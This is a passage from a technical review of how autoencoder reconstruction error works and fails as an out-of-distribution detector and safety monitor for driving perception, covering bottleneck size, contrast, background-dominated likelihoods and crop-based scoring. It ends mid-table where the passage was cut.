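Bouman and Heskes add that whether the problem appeared depended on the digits they chose as inliers and on the random seed that set the network's starting weights. Sometimes a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Some of these regions were harmless, such as one that contained slanted but acceptable 1s. An engineer who has only inliers cannot tell from their errors whether a network has a dangerous region, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for outliers with low error before relying on the detector.

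Real outliers can also fall in these regions. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, an autoencoder trained only on zeros reproduced some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros. The paper suggests that the network can reproduce them even though their bottleneck values are far from those of any training image. It therefore adds the distance between bottleneck values to the score.

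*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) makes a similar distinction. If an outlier has the same bottleneck values as some inlier, the decoder outputs that inlier, and the error is large. If its bottleneck values are unlike those of any inlier, the decoder may still copy the outlier well, which would give a low error. In SMIRK, a cone that the encoder represents like a pedestrian would come out as a pedestrian and get a high error, but a cone with unusual bottleneck values might come out as a cone and get a low error.

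### Near-identity copying

An autoencoder could also fail more generally, by copying almost everything. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this an "identical shortcut". The paper reports training three types of network on normal examples of 15 kinds of factory product at once. The networks reconstructed features that another network had computed from the photographs, rather than the pixels. As training continued, the reconstruction error on normal products kept falling, but the AUROC rose at first and then dropped sharply. Pictures decoded from the features showed that the networks had copied the defects well.

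You et al. use a one-layer network, which computes y = xw + b, to explain how an autoencoder can learn to copy its input. Training pushes y towards x, and the easiest solution is to make w the identity matrix and b zero, so the network copies any input, normal or not. A network is more likely to learn this solution when the normal data are varied, because learning the regularities of 15 kinds of product is much harder than copying the input. When You et al. trained a separate network of the simplest type for each product, detection kept improving as the error fell.

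Their one-layer network has no bottleneck, since w has as many outputs as inputs. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, object that a small enough bottleneck rules out the shortcut. They consider an autoencoder that has D values just before the bottleneck, d values in it and D values just after it, with linear layers between them. Copying everything requires

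W₁W₂ = I

where W₁ compresses D values to d, W₂ expands them again, and I is the identity matrix for D values. This gives D² equations, while the two weight matrices together contain only 2Dd numbers. Cai and colleagues conclude that copying everything is impossible if d is less than D/2. The limit is in fact less strict. The product W₁W₂ has a rank of at most d and the identity matrix has rank D, so any d below D rules out an exact copy of every input.

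An autoencoder with a small bottleneck may still copy particular outliers well, and the proof does not rule this out. In the diagonal example, the autoencoder copies (100, 100) perfectly, although it cannot copy (2, 3). Cai and colleagues observe that autoencoders with small bottlenecks still reconstruct some abnormal regions, because the networks generalise beyond their training images. They argue that the ideal bottleneck holds exactly the information needed to describe normal images and nothing about anomalies.

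They tested this by varying the size of the bottleneck. On chest X-rays, and on brain scans with and without tumours, the AUROC was highest at intermediate sizes:

| Bottleneck values | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

The best bottleneck size was four values for the X-rays but 32 for the brain scans, so a size tuned on X-rays would have been a poor choice for brain scans. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, calls bottleneck size the most effective way to control what an autoencoder can copy, but notes that researchers still find the best size from test results, which requires examples of the anomalies.

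Bouman and Heskes used a bottleneck of only two values to rule out the identical shortcut, and their autoencoders still copied constructed outliers almost perfectly. This does not contradict the proof by Cai and colleagues, because an autoencoder with a bottleneck too small to copy every input can still copy some outliers.

An autoencoder with enough capacity can copy even unfamiliar images almost exactly. Yamaç and colleagues trained one on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested it on degraded ones. Its copies of clean and strongly blurred video frames both had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 63 decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a mean squared error of about 0.0000005, or a typical difference of 0.0007 per pixel, less than a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The average AUROC over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes was 0.504,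 close to chance. Only added noise was easy to detect, with an AUROC of 1.

The bottleneck of SMIRK's final autoencoder had 1,024 values. That is too few to copy every possible crop but far more than the simulated scenes should need, so the autoencoder could have used some of them to describe unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues do not say how large the bottleneck was when they used whole images.

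### Contrast and fine detail

An object can get a low error even if the autoencoder removes it completely. Suppose the copy shows bare road where a traffic cone stands. The error at each pixel is the squared difference in brightness between the cone and the road. On a road with brightness 0.40, a white cone with brightness 0.90 produces an error of 0.25 at each pixel. A grey cone with brightness 0.45 produces an error of only 0.0025, a hundred times less.

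Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, measured this blind spot in brain scans of healthy people. They scaled brightness from 0 to 1, so the brain averaged about 0.45, and added a disc of uniform brightness to each scan. They first simulated an autoencoder that removes the disc perfectly but slightly blurs everything else. Even a little blur made discs of brightness 0.2 to 0.6 much harder to find, because most healthy tissue lies in that range. The errors that blur caused at the edges of healthy structures were often larger than the error at the disc.

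A disc with scrambled pixels, and so an extreme texture, was no easier to find than a uniform disc of average brightness. Meissen and colleagues conclude that texture is irrelevant. This holds for their simulated autoencoder, which always removes the disc. A real autoencoder may copy the object instead, and then texture matters because fine detail is harder to copy than a smooth surface.

They also trained real autoencoders of different sizes. When the networks were given the healthy scan, so the copy could not contain the disc, those with larger bottlenecks found the disc slightly better. When the networks were given the scan with the disc, as they would be in practice, those with smaller bottlenecks did better, because the networks that copied healthy tissue most accurately tended to copy the disc as well.

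The study measured how well the errors located the disc within a scan, not how well they ranked whole images. It also used only greyscale images and artificial anomalies. Meissen and colleagues expect the blind spot to be less severe in colour images, where an object as bright as its surroundings can still differ in hue. But *IterMask3D* (2025), a later paper on brain scans, notes that reconstruction methods are less sensitive to anomalies that cause weak local errors.

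Smoothness can even give an outlier a lower error than an inlier. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder on clean and blurred versions of the same video frames. The signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions rose from 27.59 decibels for clean frames to 37.01 for the most strongly blurred ones, so the error fell to about a ninth. The average AUROC over seven tests with blur was 0.133, which means the detector usually gave sharp inliers a higher outlier score than blurred outliers. Variational autoencoders tend to preserve broad shapes but lose fine detail, and blurred images contain little fine detail.

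Dark images may get low errors too. Zhou shows that the largest possible distance between an input and its copy is roughly proportional to the overall size of the input values. An autoencoder whose layers add no constants copies a completely black image perfectly, because an input of all zeros produces an output of all zeros.

A smooth object can therefore lower the error of a whole driving image. If a plain grey box hides a patch of grass, and the autoencoder copies the box better than it would have copied the grass, D is negative. The image with the box then tends to score below the same image without it, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. Higher resolution or a steadier background would not correct this, because the image with the box would still tend to get the lower score.

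SMIRK's shapes were smooth, yet the final autoencoder rejected every one it received as a crop, so it must have reconstructed them clearly worse than it reconstructed most pedestrians. This is some evidence that reconstructing the shapes well did not cause the whole-image failure, but a network trained on whole images may reconstruct the same shapes differently.

### Likelihoods dominated by the background

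Detectors based on generative models have a similar problem. A generative model learns which images are probable, and many can calculate a new image's probability, called its likelihood. A detector can then treat images with low likelihoods as outliers. But in 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

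The logarithm of the likelihood is often a sum over pixels, as the reconstruction error is. A model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it calculates

log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | earlier pixels)

In a model where each pixel differs from its reconstruction by normally distributed noise of fixed variance, the squared reconstruction error equals the negative log-likelihood, apart from constants. Both scores include a term for every background pixel.

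Ren, Liu and colleagues found in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) that the background can dominate this sum. They trained a model on small pictures of clothing against a black background and tested it on handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.089, which means that a random digit got a higher likelihood than a random piece of clothing about 91% of the time. The correlation between the likelihood and the share of black pixels was 0.85. Black background is easy to predict, and the pictures of digits contain more of it.

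Their correction uses a background model, p₀. This has the same design as the main model, but its training images contain random changes, typically to 10% to 20% of the pixels. The changes disrupt the shapes of the clothes while leaving general properties such as the amount of black roughly intact. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its terms cancel, and a low ratio marks an outlier. A made-up example with 784 pixels shows how this reverses the ranking:

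| | Clothing | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Background pixels | 400 | 634 |
| Object pixels | 384 | 150 |
| Log-likelihood per background pixel, both models | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Log-likelihood per object pixel, main model | −3 | −5 |
| Log-likelihood per object pixel, background model | −4 | −5 |
| Total, main model | −1,192 | −813 |
| Total, background model | −1,576 | −813 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 384 | 0 |

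The main model assigns a lower probability to each pixel of the digit than to each pixel of the clothing. The digit still has the higher total log-probability because it has fewer object pixels. Subtracting the background model's total leaves only the evidence that the object looks like clothing.

The correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The improvement was smaller for DNA from unknown bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755. The method still requires choosing how many pixels to change when training the background model. Ren and colleagues used other outliers to help make this choice, and they report that simulated outliers also work.

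A few months later, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) offered the broader explanation that these models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images. Serrà and colleagues started with images of random noise and replaced larger and larger blocks of pixels with their average colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler and was highest for those of a single colour. They also compressed images from many collections without loss, as a PNG file does, and used the compressed size as a measure of complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would have detected outliers about as well as the model did.

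Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the compressed size, in bits per value, from the negative log-likelihood. This amounts to a likelihood ratio with the compression program in place of the background model, and it requires no second round of training. With a model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, it changed the AUROC as follows:

| Outliers | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
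| Images of a single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction helped most with outliers much simpler than the inliers. It helped much less with Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are more like those in CIFAR-10, and with another model it lowered the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

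Newer models still have this problem. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reproduced it with Glow and found it in a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. The paper also describes an alternative by Nalisnick and colleagues, which flags an image if its likelihood is much higher or much lower than the average for familiar images. This can catch an image that is unusually easy to predict, but not an outlier with an average likelihood.

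Similar corrections might help a reconstruction-based detector if scene complexity causes much of the variation in its errors. A road lined with trees would no longer score higher than an open road merely because it has more detail. This would reduce s, the spread of the inlier errors in the separation formula, but it would not increase the object's size or the autoencoder's error on it. All of these tests used outliers that differed from the inliers as whole images, so they do not show how well the corrected scores detect a small object in a familiar scene.

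### Measuring the error inside the object

The test suggested earlier, which averages a whole-image autoencoder's errors only inside the object's region, can also distinguish dilution from good copying.

Other fields already use parts of this procedure. *Patch vs. Global Image-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Brain Scans* (2021) notes that one map of reconstruction errors can provide scores for single points, regions or the whole image. *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) describes a check on warning symbols in a car's dashboard display. The check restricts the error map to the symbol's shape, so that errors in the background cannot affect the score. The paper reports that this is more robust than using the whole map.

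A simulator makes the measurement easier, because engineers can render the same scene with and without the object and know exactly which pixels it covers. The render without the object gives the normal error for that region. Engineers can also render a familiar pedestrian in the same place to check whether the autoencoder reconstructs all small figures badly.

| Error inside the shape | Error inside a pedestrian in the same place | Likely explanation |
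|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Dilution: the local error separates them, but the average over the image hides it |
| High | High | The autoencoder copies neither, so it has not learned what pedestrians look like |
| Low | Low | Good copying, or too little contrast with the road |
| Low | High | The shape is smoother or has less contrast than the pedestrian |

Looking at the autoencoder's copy of the image can also help explain a low error. If the copy shows the unfamiliar shape, the autoencoder has reproduced it. If the copy shows bare road, the autoencoder has removed the shape, but the shape and the road are too similar in colour for this to raise the error much. A smaller bottleneck might stop the autoencoder from reproducing the shape, but it would not help with the lack of contrast. Comparing learned features instead of pixels might help in either case.

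*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis for industrial control systems. It separates failures of the model that produces the errors from failures of the rule that turns those errors into a score and an alarm. Copying an unfamiliar image well is a failure of the model, while dilution is a failure of the scoring rule, which engineers can change without retraining the autoencoder. Borg and colleagues' explanation implies that the error is high inside the shapes, but they do not report a high error there.

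## What whole-image error detects in driving scenes

Averaging reconstruction error over a whole image dilutes the error from a small object but not from fog or nightfall, so the average should detect image-wide changes more easily than unfamiliar objects. Published results do not consistently fit this pattern. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained autoencoders on images of real German roads, and the errors did not separate those roads from entirely different scenes. Yet Mosin and colleagues' best autoencoders detected vehicles on an otherwise empty simulated highway almost perfectly. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, mixed both kinds of outlier in real corridors and got a result between these two.

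| Study | Inliers | Image size | Outliers | Part of image affected | Error averaged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornauer and colleagues | Real German roads | 640 × 192 | Rooms, Indian roads, computer-generated roads | All of it | Absolute | 0.52 and 0.35 |
| Mosin and colleagues | Simulated empty highway (Pro-SiVIC) | 320 × 192 | Vehicles | Not reported | Squared | 0.39 to 0.98 |
| Mosin and colleagues | Simulated empty highway (CARLA) | 320 × 224 | Vehicles | Not reported | Squared | 0.05 to 0.99 |
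| Mantegazza and colleagues | Real corridors | 64 × 64 | 16 types, from defocused images to small screws | From very little to all of it | Squared | 0.67 |

### Image-wide changes on real roads

Hornauer and colleagues wanted to know when to distrust a depth-estimation network, which estimates the distance to every point in a single camera image. They used two such networks, both trained on KITTI, a collection of driving images recorded in Germany. Both networks were less accurate on the outliers. On computer-generated roads, for example, one network's average relative error in distance rose from 9% to 31%.

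For each network, the researchers also trained an ordinary autoencoder of similar design on KITTI. They compared its errors on 652 new KITTI images with its errors on 300 images from each of the three outlier sets. The average AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.35, so one autoencoder was close to chance and the other tended to give outliers the lower error. Both autoencoders copied the KITTI images well, but they copied the outliers well too. The outliers filled the whole image, so f in the separation formula, f · D / s, was 1, but D was close to zero or negative.

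Hornauer and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the depth network's own encoder fixed and training only a new decoder to rebuild the image from its output. This raised the average AUROCs to 0.96 and 0.98. The decoder reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar scenes but gave them the wrong colours. Their explanation is that an encoder trained to copy images learns features that work on any image, while one trained to estimate depth keeps features suited to the roads it was trained on.

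Results had looked much better in simulation, both in Henriksson and colleagues' test with fog and city streets and in the SMIRK engineers' trials with fog and nightfall.

### Predicting failures instead of outliers

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, the best-known driving monitor based on reconstruction error. Its purpose is to warn that a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road, rather than to detect unfamiliar images.

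The researchers trained three steering networks on sunny images from the Udacity driving simulator, cropped to 200 by 66 pixels. The cars then drove on three tracks in darkness, rain, snow and fog, alone or in combination. SelfOracle calculates the mean squared reconstruction error of each camera image and averages it over several successive images, so that a single odd frame does not set off an alarm. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from sunny driving and set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of those errors should exceed it.

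The best version used a variational autoencoder and predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of sunny driving, roughly one a minute, and in 11.9% of windows in the changed conditions. The paper's introduction reports the 77% together with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results do not support this. A stricter threshold, designed for a 1% false-alarm rate, cut the sunny false alarms to 0.2% but predicted only 56% of failures.

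Detecting unfamiliar images is different from predicting driving failures. If an alarm sounds in light rain but the car drives safely, Stocco and colleagues count the alarm as false, even though the rain was unfamiliar. Some of the alarms counted in the 11.9% may therefore be successful outlier detections. A car can also leave the road in familiar sunshine because its steering network is poor, and a perfect outlier detector would raise no alarm.

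SelfOracle may have mainly detected the weather. Its predictions were hardly worse when they had to come earlier, up to about six seconds before the failure. Stocco and colleagues suggest this may be because the simulated weather changed smoothly and continuously, so the images were already unusual long before anything went wrong.

### SelfOracle against later monitors

A fairer test of failure prediction includes failures in good weather. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) added deliberately faulty versions of a steering network, which sometimes failed on the sunny track. Their monitor, also called ThirdEye, uses attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image influences the steering.

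They ranked the monitors by F3, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that were right) with recall R (the share of failures caught), and gives recall much more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

ThirdEye averaged 85% and SelfOracle 57%. The real gap is probably smaller. For SelfOracle in severe weather, the paper reports an average precision of 23%, an average recall of 87% and an F3 of 33%, but applying the F3 formula to the average precision and recall gives about 68%.

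*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) repeated the comparison with adjusted time windows and a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. It added deep ensembles, in which several steering networks with different starting weights process the same image, and strong disagreement between them counts as a warning. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor caught one to three seconds in advance.

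| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 75% | 89% |
| Faulty steering network in sunshine | 57% | 95% | 92% |

SelfOracle now had a higher average F3 than ThirdEye, 75% against 66%, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. The ensemble scored higher than both, at 90%, and was about five times as fast as SelfOracle. The paper reports each monitor's results at its best-performing threshold, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

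The failures in sunshine show the limit of reconstruction error most clearly. SelfOracle caught 82% of them one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. *ThirdEye* describes one case in which a faulty network failed to steer the car around a right-hand bend, and the car went straight on. SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road, when the view had become unfamiliar.

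### Vehicles on an empty highway

Mosin and colleagues, working with Volvo Cars, provide the strongest evidence that whole-image error can detect an object. They ran 27 experiments with five types of autoencoder, using images of empty highways as inliers and images of highways with cars, trucks, motorcycles or bicycles as outliers.

One dataset came from Pro-SiVIC, the simulator used for SMIRK, and its images were originally the same size as SMIRK's. It had 256 training images, 100 test images of empty roads and 31 test images with vehicles. The other came from CARLA, a simulator with more realistic light, shadows and reflections. It had 389 training images, 48 test images of empty roads and 50 test images with vehicles.

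The researchers built a small convolutional autoencoder with 3 million weights and a large one with 22 million. They tested each with and without skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder around the bottleneck. They also tested four autoencoders from the SelfOracle study. The AUROCs below are for reconstruction error after 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Autoencoder | Pro-SiVIC | CARLA |
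|---|---|---|
| Small, with skip connections | 0.976 | 0.525 |
| Small, without | 0.808 | 0.929 |
| Large, with skip connections | 0.898 | 0.993 |
| Large, without | 0.902 | 0.332 |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 0.813 | 0.903 |
| SelfOracle, one hidden layer | 0.820 | 0.046 |
| SelfOracle, five hidden layers | 0.897 | 0.165 |
| SelfOracle, variational | 0.845 | 0.202 |

All of these autoencoders did reasonably well on Pro-SiVIC, but on CARLA three scored above 0.9 and the other five were near chance or worse. The best autoencoder for Pro-SiVIC scored only 0.525 on CARLA. When it was trained for 50 passes instead of 1,000, its score on Pro-SiVIC dropped to 0.405.

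An engineer who had only inlier images could not have known which autoencoder to choose. On CARLA, the training error of the large one without skip connections was stable after 1,000 passes, but its AUROC was 0.332. The figures of 0.976 and 0.993 are the highest of 12 results on each dataset, chosen using the test images, so they are best cases that a new design is unlikely to match.

The lowest AUROC, 0.046, means that an image with vehicles had lower error than an image without them in about 95% of pairs, so the error separated the two groups well but in the wrong direction. Mosin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The vehicles may have been easier to reconstruct than the scenery they hid, as smooth objects can be. Or the two groups may have differed in something besides the vehicles, such as the stretch of road, although the researchers designed them to share the same landscape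 and weather.

Skip connections helped the best autoencoder on both datasets, which is surprising because they make it easier to copy any input. Based on the layer sizes Mosin and colleagues give, even the small autoencoder's narrowest layer held about 490,000 values, more than twice as many as the image. The network evidently learned to copy empty highways better than vehicles without a bottleneck that forced it to. This may depend on training with a few hundred very similar images, since Hornauer and colleagues' autoencoders copied unfamiliar scenes well after training on more varied real roads.

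### Reconstruction error or bottleneck values

Mosin and colleagues compared reconstruction error with a score based on the bottleneck. For the bottleneck score, they averaged each of the 512 feature maps and gave the resulting 512 numbers per image to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. The best AUROC for reconstruction error was higher on both datasets, at 0.976 against 0.954 on Pro-SiVIC and 0.993 against 0.678 on CARLA.

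The ranking changes if a safety cage must catch every vehicle. On Pro-SiVIC, reconstruction error could detect 30 of the 31 vehicle images with 5% false alarms, but catching the last one raised false alarms to 61%. The bottleneck score caught all 31 with 13% false alarms. On CARLA, the best-performing reconstruction error caught all 50 vehicle images with 8% false alarms, or four of the 48 empty roads.

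Colour also affected the two scores differently. Most vehicles in the Pro-SiVIC test were yellow, so the researchers repainted the yellow ones grey, like the road. In another test, they removed all colour and retrained the autoencoder.

| Pro-SiVIC images | Reconstruction error | Bottleneck values |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Yellow vehicles repainted grey | 0.947 or 0.965 | 0.954 |
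| Greyscale | 0.727 or 0.703 | 0.871 or 0.868 |

Some figures differ between the paper's text and its summary table, but the pattern is the same in both. An image of a yellow car had the highest reconstruction error of all the vehicle images, 0.246 on a normalised scale. After the researchers painted the car grey, the error fell to 0.101, below the average for images with vehicles. The car's size and shape had not changed, so the large error came mostly from its contrast with the road.

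### Why the vehicles stood out

Contrast helps explain why whole-image error detected the vehicles despite dilution, and their size may also have helped. If the Pro-SiVIC camera had SMIRK's 45-degree angle of view, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall would cover about 1% of the image at 25 metres, three times as much as the pedestrian in the earlier example. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 4 metres tall would cover 3.7% at the same distance.

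If inlier errors have the spread assumed earlier, 0.0002, an object covering 1% of the image needs a D of about 0.057 to reach an AUROC of 0.976, which is a typical difference of 0.24 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. A yellow car on a grey road could easily produce a difference this large, but a grey car might not.

What the inliers contain probably matters more. Mosin and colleagues' inliers contained no road users, so the error only had to be higher when something was on the road. In SMIRK, the inliers included pedestrians, and the error had to be higher for a cone than for a person. An autoencoder that replaces every object with bare road could do the first task but not the second.

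The highway results therefore show that a local object can remain detectable in an error averaged over 184,320 values. They do not show that whole-image error would have worked for SMIRK with a better autoencoder. Mosin and colleagues chose the empty road as the simplest starting case and suggest treating ordinary cars as inliers in later work. A test with cars as inliers and an animal as the outlier would be much closer to SMIRK's problem.

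### Screws, puddles and people in a corridor

Mantegazza and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot through university and office corridors. Their dataset has 132,838 real images, far more than the highway tests used. Normal images show tidy, empty corridors. The outliers include defocused images, open doors, water puddles, people, and small screws on the floor.

The researchers shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves 12,288 colour values, and trained an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 values. Its mean squared error had an AUROC of 0.67, and its mean absolute error had an AUROC of 0.64. Squaring should give more weight to small objects with large errors, but the gap is small and comes from a single trained autoencoder.

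This image has only a fifteenth as many values as Mosin and colleagues' Pro-SiVIC images, yet the AUROC was far lower. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, but having few values clearly did not ensure good detection. Shrinking an image can even harm detection, because each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones, and a screw that covered only a few pixels would blend into the floor before the autoencoder received the image.

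In Mantegazza and colleagues' test, a second model, which estimated how common each image's 128 bottleneck values were among normal images, raised the AUROC to 0.73. Training this model with known outliers raised it to 0.80. The paper doesn't report reconstruction results separately for each type of outlier, so the overall AUROC of 0.67 for reconstruction error could combine good detection of defocused images with almost no detection of screws.

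### From simulated roads to real ones

Mosin and colleagues also ran a pilot on real images before turning to simulators. They trained the small autoencoder with skip connections for 1,000 passes on 266 empty-road images from KITTI. The pilot is easy to compare with the simulated test, in which they trained the same design for 1,000 passes on 256 images from Pro-SiVIC.

The AUROC for detecting vehicles was 0.613 on KITTI and 0.976 on the simulated Pro-SiVIC dataset. The KITTI test had only 57 images of empty roads and 31 with vehicles, so its uncertainty range is wide, roughly 0.49 to 0.74, and includes the 0.5 expected from chance. Even the top of that range is far below the Pro-SiVIC result.

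The error maps suggest why. The autoencoder made large errors along the edges of treetops, which are common in ordinary road scenes. A red car stood out in its error map, but the map for a silver car resembled the one for an empty road. Real scenery probably increased the spread of inlier errors, s, while the silver car added little extra error, D. The pilot did not measure either effect. The autoencoder may also have been poorly trained for such varied scenes because there were few images.

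Simulators still let engineers compare the same road with and without an object, change only a car's colour, or let a car crash to find out whether the alarm came in time. But a simulated scene with a nearly constant background doesn't show how much the reconstruction errors of ordinary images vary on real roads, and the alarm threshold depends on that variation. A high AUROC on simulated roads shows that an object can leave a detectable error under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on a road with trees, shadows and traffic.

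### Where reconstruction error ranks now

In 2019 SelfOracle detected more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad, a monitor based on image features. By 2024 deep ensembles were outperforming SelfOracle, and research from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on other signals.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on real and synthetic driving images. The inliers were images of German city streets, and the outliers included fog and real hazards on the road. The best detectors, which outperformed existing outlier detectors, measured how common an image's features were in the training data, using features from large networks already trained on very varied images. Keser and colleagues argue that autoencoders trained on limited data usually fail to learn rich enough features for such complex scenes.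 They also cite an earlier comparison in which variational autoencoders did worse than two other methods at detecting image-wide changes.

The benchmark also links unfamiliar images to mistakes. Keser and colleagues used their scores to filter the images given to semantic segmentation networks, which classify every pixel. The more unfamiliar images they removed, the better the networks segmented the rest. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning of mistakes, though it is not the same as a mistake.

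Some newer monitors predict failures without judging whether the image is unfamiliar. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani and Hogale, 2026) studied one network that maps lanes and another that plans the car's path. For the path planner, a predictor using the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868. A predictor using only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. The feature-based predictor was trained on labelled failures, which an autoencoder does not need.

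*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests a different kind of monitor, for driving models that write out a reason before planning a path. The monitor checks whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. The tests used 3D scenes rebuilt from real drives. In 100 cases where the stated reason was sound, 26 paths did not match the manoeuvre, and 27% of those were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching paths. Even on a familiar road, where an autoencoder's reconstruction error would be low, a car may steer into the kerb instead of making the stated lane change.

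## Scoring part of the image, or learned features

A detector can stop the background from dominating its score by scoring only part of the image or by comparing learned features instead of pixels. Scoring only part of the image reduces dilution by raising f, the object's share of the scored area, in the separation formula f · D / s. It does not help detect an object that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

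Learned features, the values a trained network computes from an image, mainly help when the autoencoder copies an unfamiliar object well or the object has low contrast with its background. A grey cone and a grey road have similar pixel values but may have very different features. Features can also be less sensitive to leaves and shadows, which lowers s, the spread of the inlier scores.

### Crops around detected objects

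SMIRK's autoencoder worked far better on crops than on whole images, and any system with an object detector can also score crops. If an object fills half of its crop, f is 0.5 however far the object is from the camera.

The main drawback is that the autoencoder depends on the object detector. If the detector draws no box around a fallen crate, the autoencoder never receives that part of the image. This matters little when the cage only has to cancel false detections, as in SMIRK. A cage meant to warn of any unfamiliar object needs a detector that also finds objects it cannot classify. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 80% of unfamiliar objects, and the autoencoder rejects 95% of those. Together they catch 76% of unfamiliar objects, and even a perfect autoencoder would raise this only to 80%.

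Stretching every crop to the same size and proportions discards more information. A doll 40 centimetres tall and an adult come out equally tall. A ball has a square bounding box, so stretching it to the proportions of the 62-by-18-pixel figure in the earlier example turns it into an ellipse more than three times as tall as it is wide. If the system knows the distance, it can work out the object's real height from the height of the original box. At 25 metres, a box 62 pixels high in SMIRK's image contains something about 1.7 metres tall. A separate rule could then reject a "pedestrian" 40 centimetres tall.

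In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) tested crops from real video filmed by a camera on a commuter train. They had 8,351 crops of people and 8,340 of trains, and used 5,001 false detections as outliers. They rescaled every crop to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a variational autoencoder on 60% of the crops of people and trains.

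The researchers compared each crop with its copy using LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a trained image network and measures how much their features differ. They also computed a score from the bottleneck values, put it and the LPIPS error on a common scale, and used the larger. The AUROC was 0.879 with one bottleneck score and 0.888 with another. At 0.888, a random false detection scored lower than a random person or train about 11% of the time.

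Orglmeister and colleagues partly credit their uniform data, since the camera filmed people and trains from similar angles and in similar light. The same design did worse when the inliers were ImageNet photographs, which are more varied. Its AUROC was then 0.696 for outliers that resembled the inliers and 0.801 for those that did not.

Nitsch and colleagues used a classifier instead of an autoencoder to check crops. They trained it on crops of road users from two driving datasets. During training, a second network generated images near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learned to spread its confidence evenly over all classes for these images. To check a new crop, they compared the classifier's output values before the softmax with the average values for the predicted class. They used cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions of the values and not on their overall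 size.

This score was among the best in all the experiments, and it takes little extra computation because the classifier already computes the values. However, the outliers were general ImageNet photographs, some of which may have shown cars. A strange object cropped from a road scene would probably be harder to detect, because it shares its lighting and background with the inliers.

### From an error map to one score

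A detector can also look for local errors over the whole image, which removes the need for bounding boxes. It works in five steps:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds the image, either whole or one patch at a time.
2. The program squares the difference at every pixel, which produces a map of local errors.
3. It averages the errors within each patch, so that a single badly copied pixel counts for little.
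4. It ranks the patches. The maximum score is the highest patch error, and the top-k score is the average of the k highest.
5. It compares the result with a threshold derived from the same score on inlier images.

The choice of score affects the ranking, as this made-up example shows. Each image has 100 patches, and each patch has an error of 0.001 unless the table gives a different value.

| Image | Mean | Maximum | Top 3 |
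|---|---|---|---|
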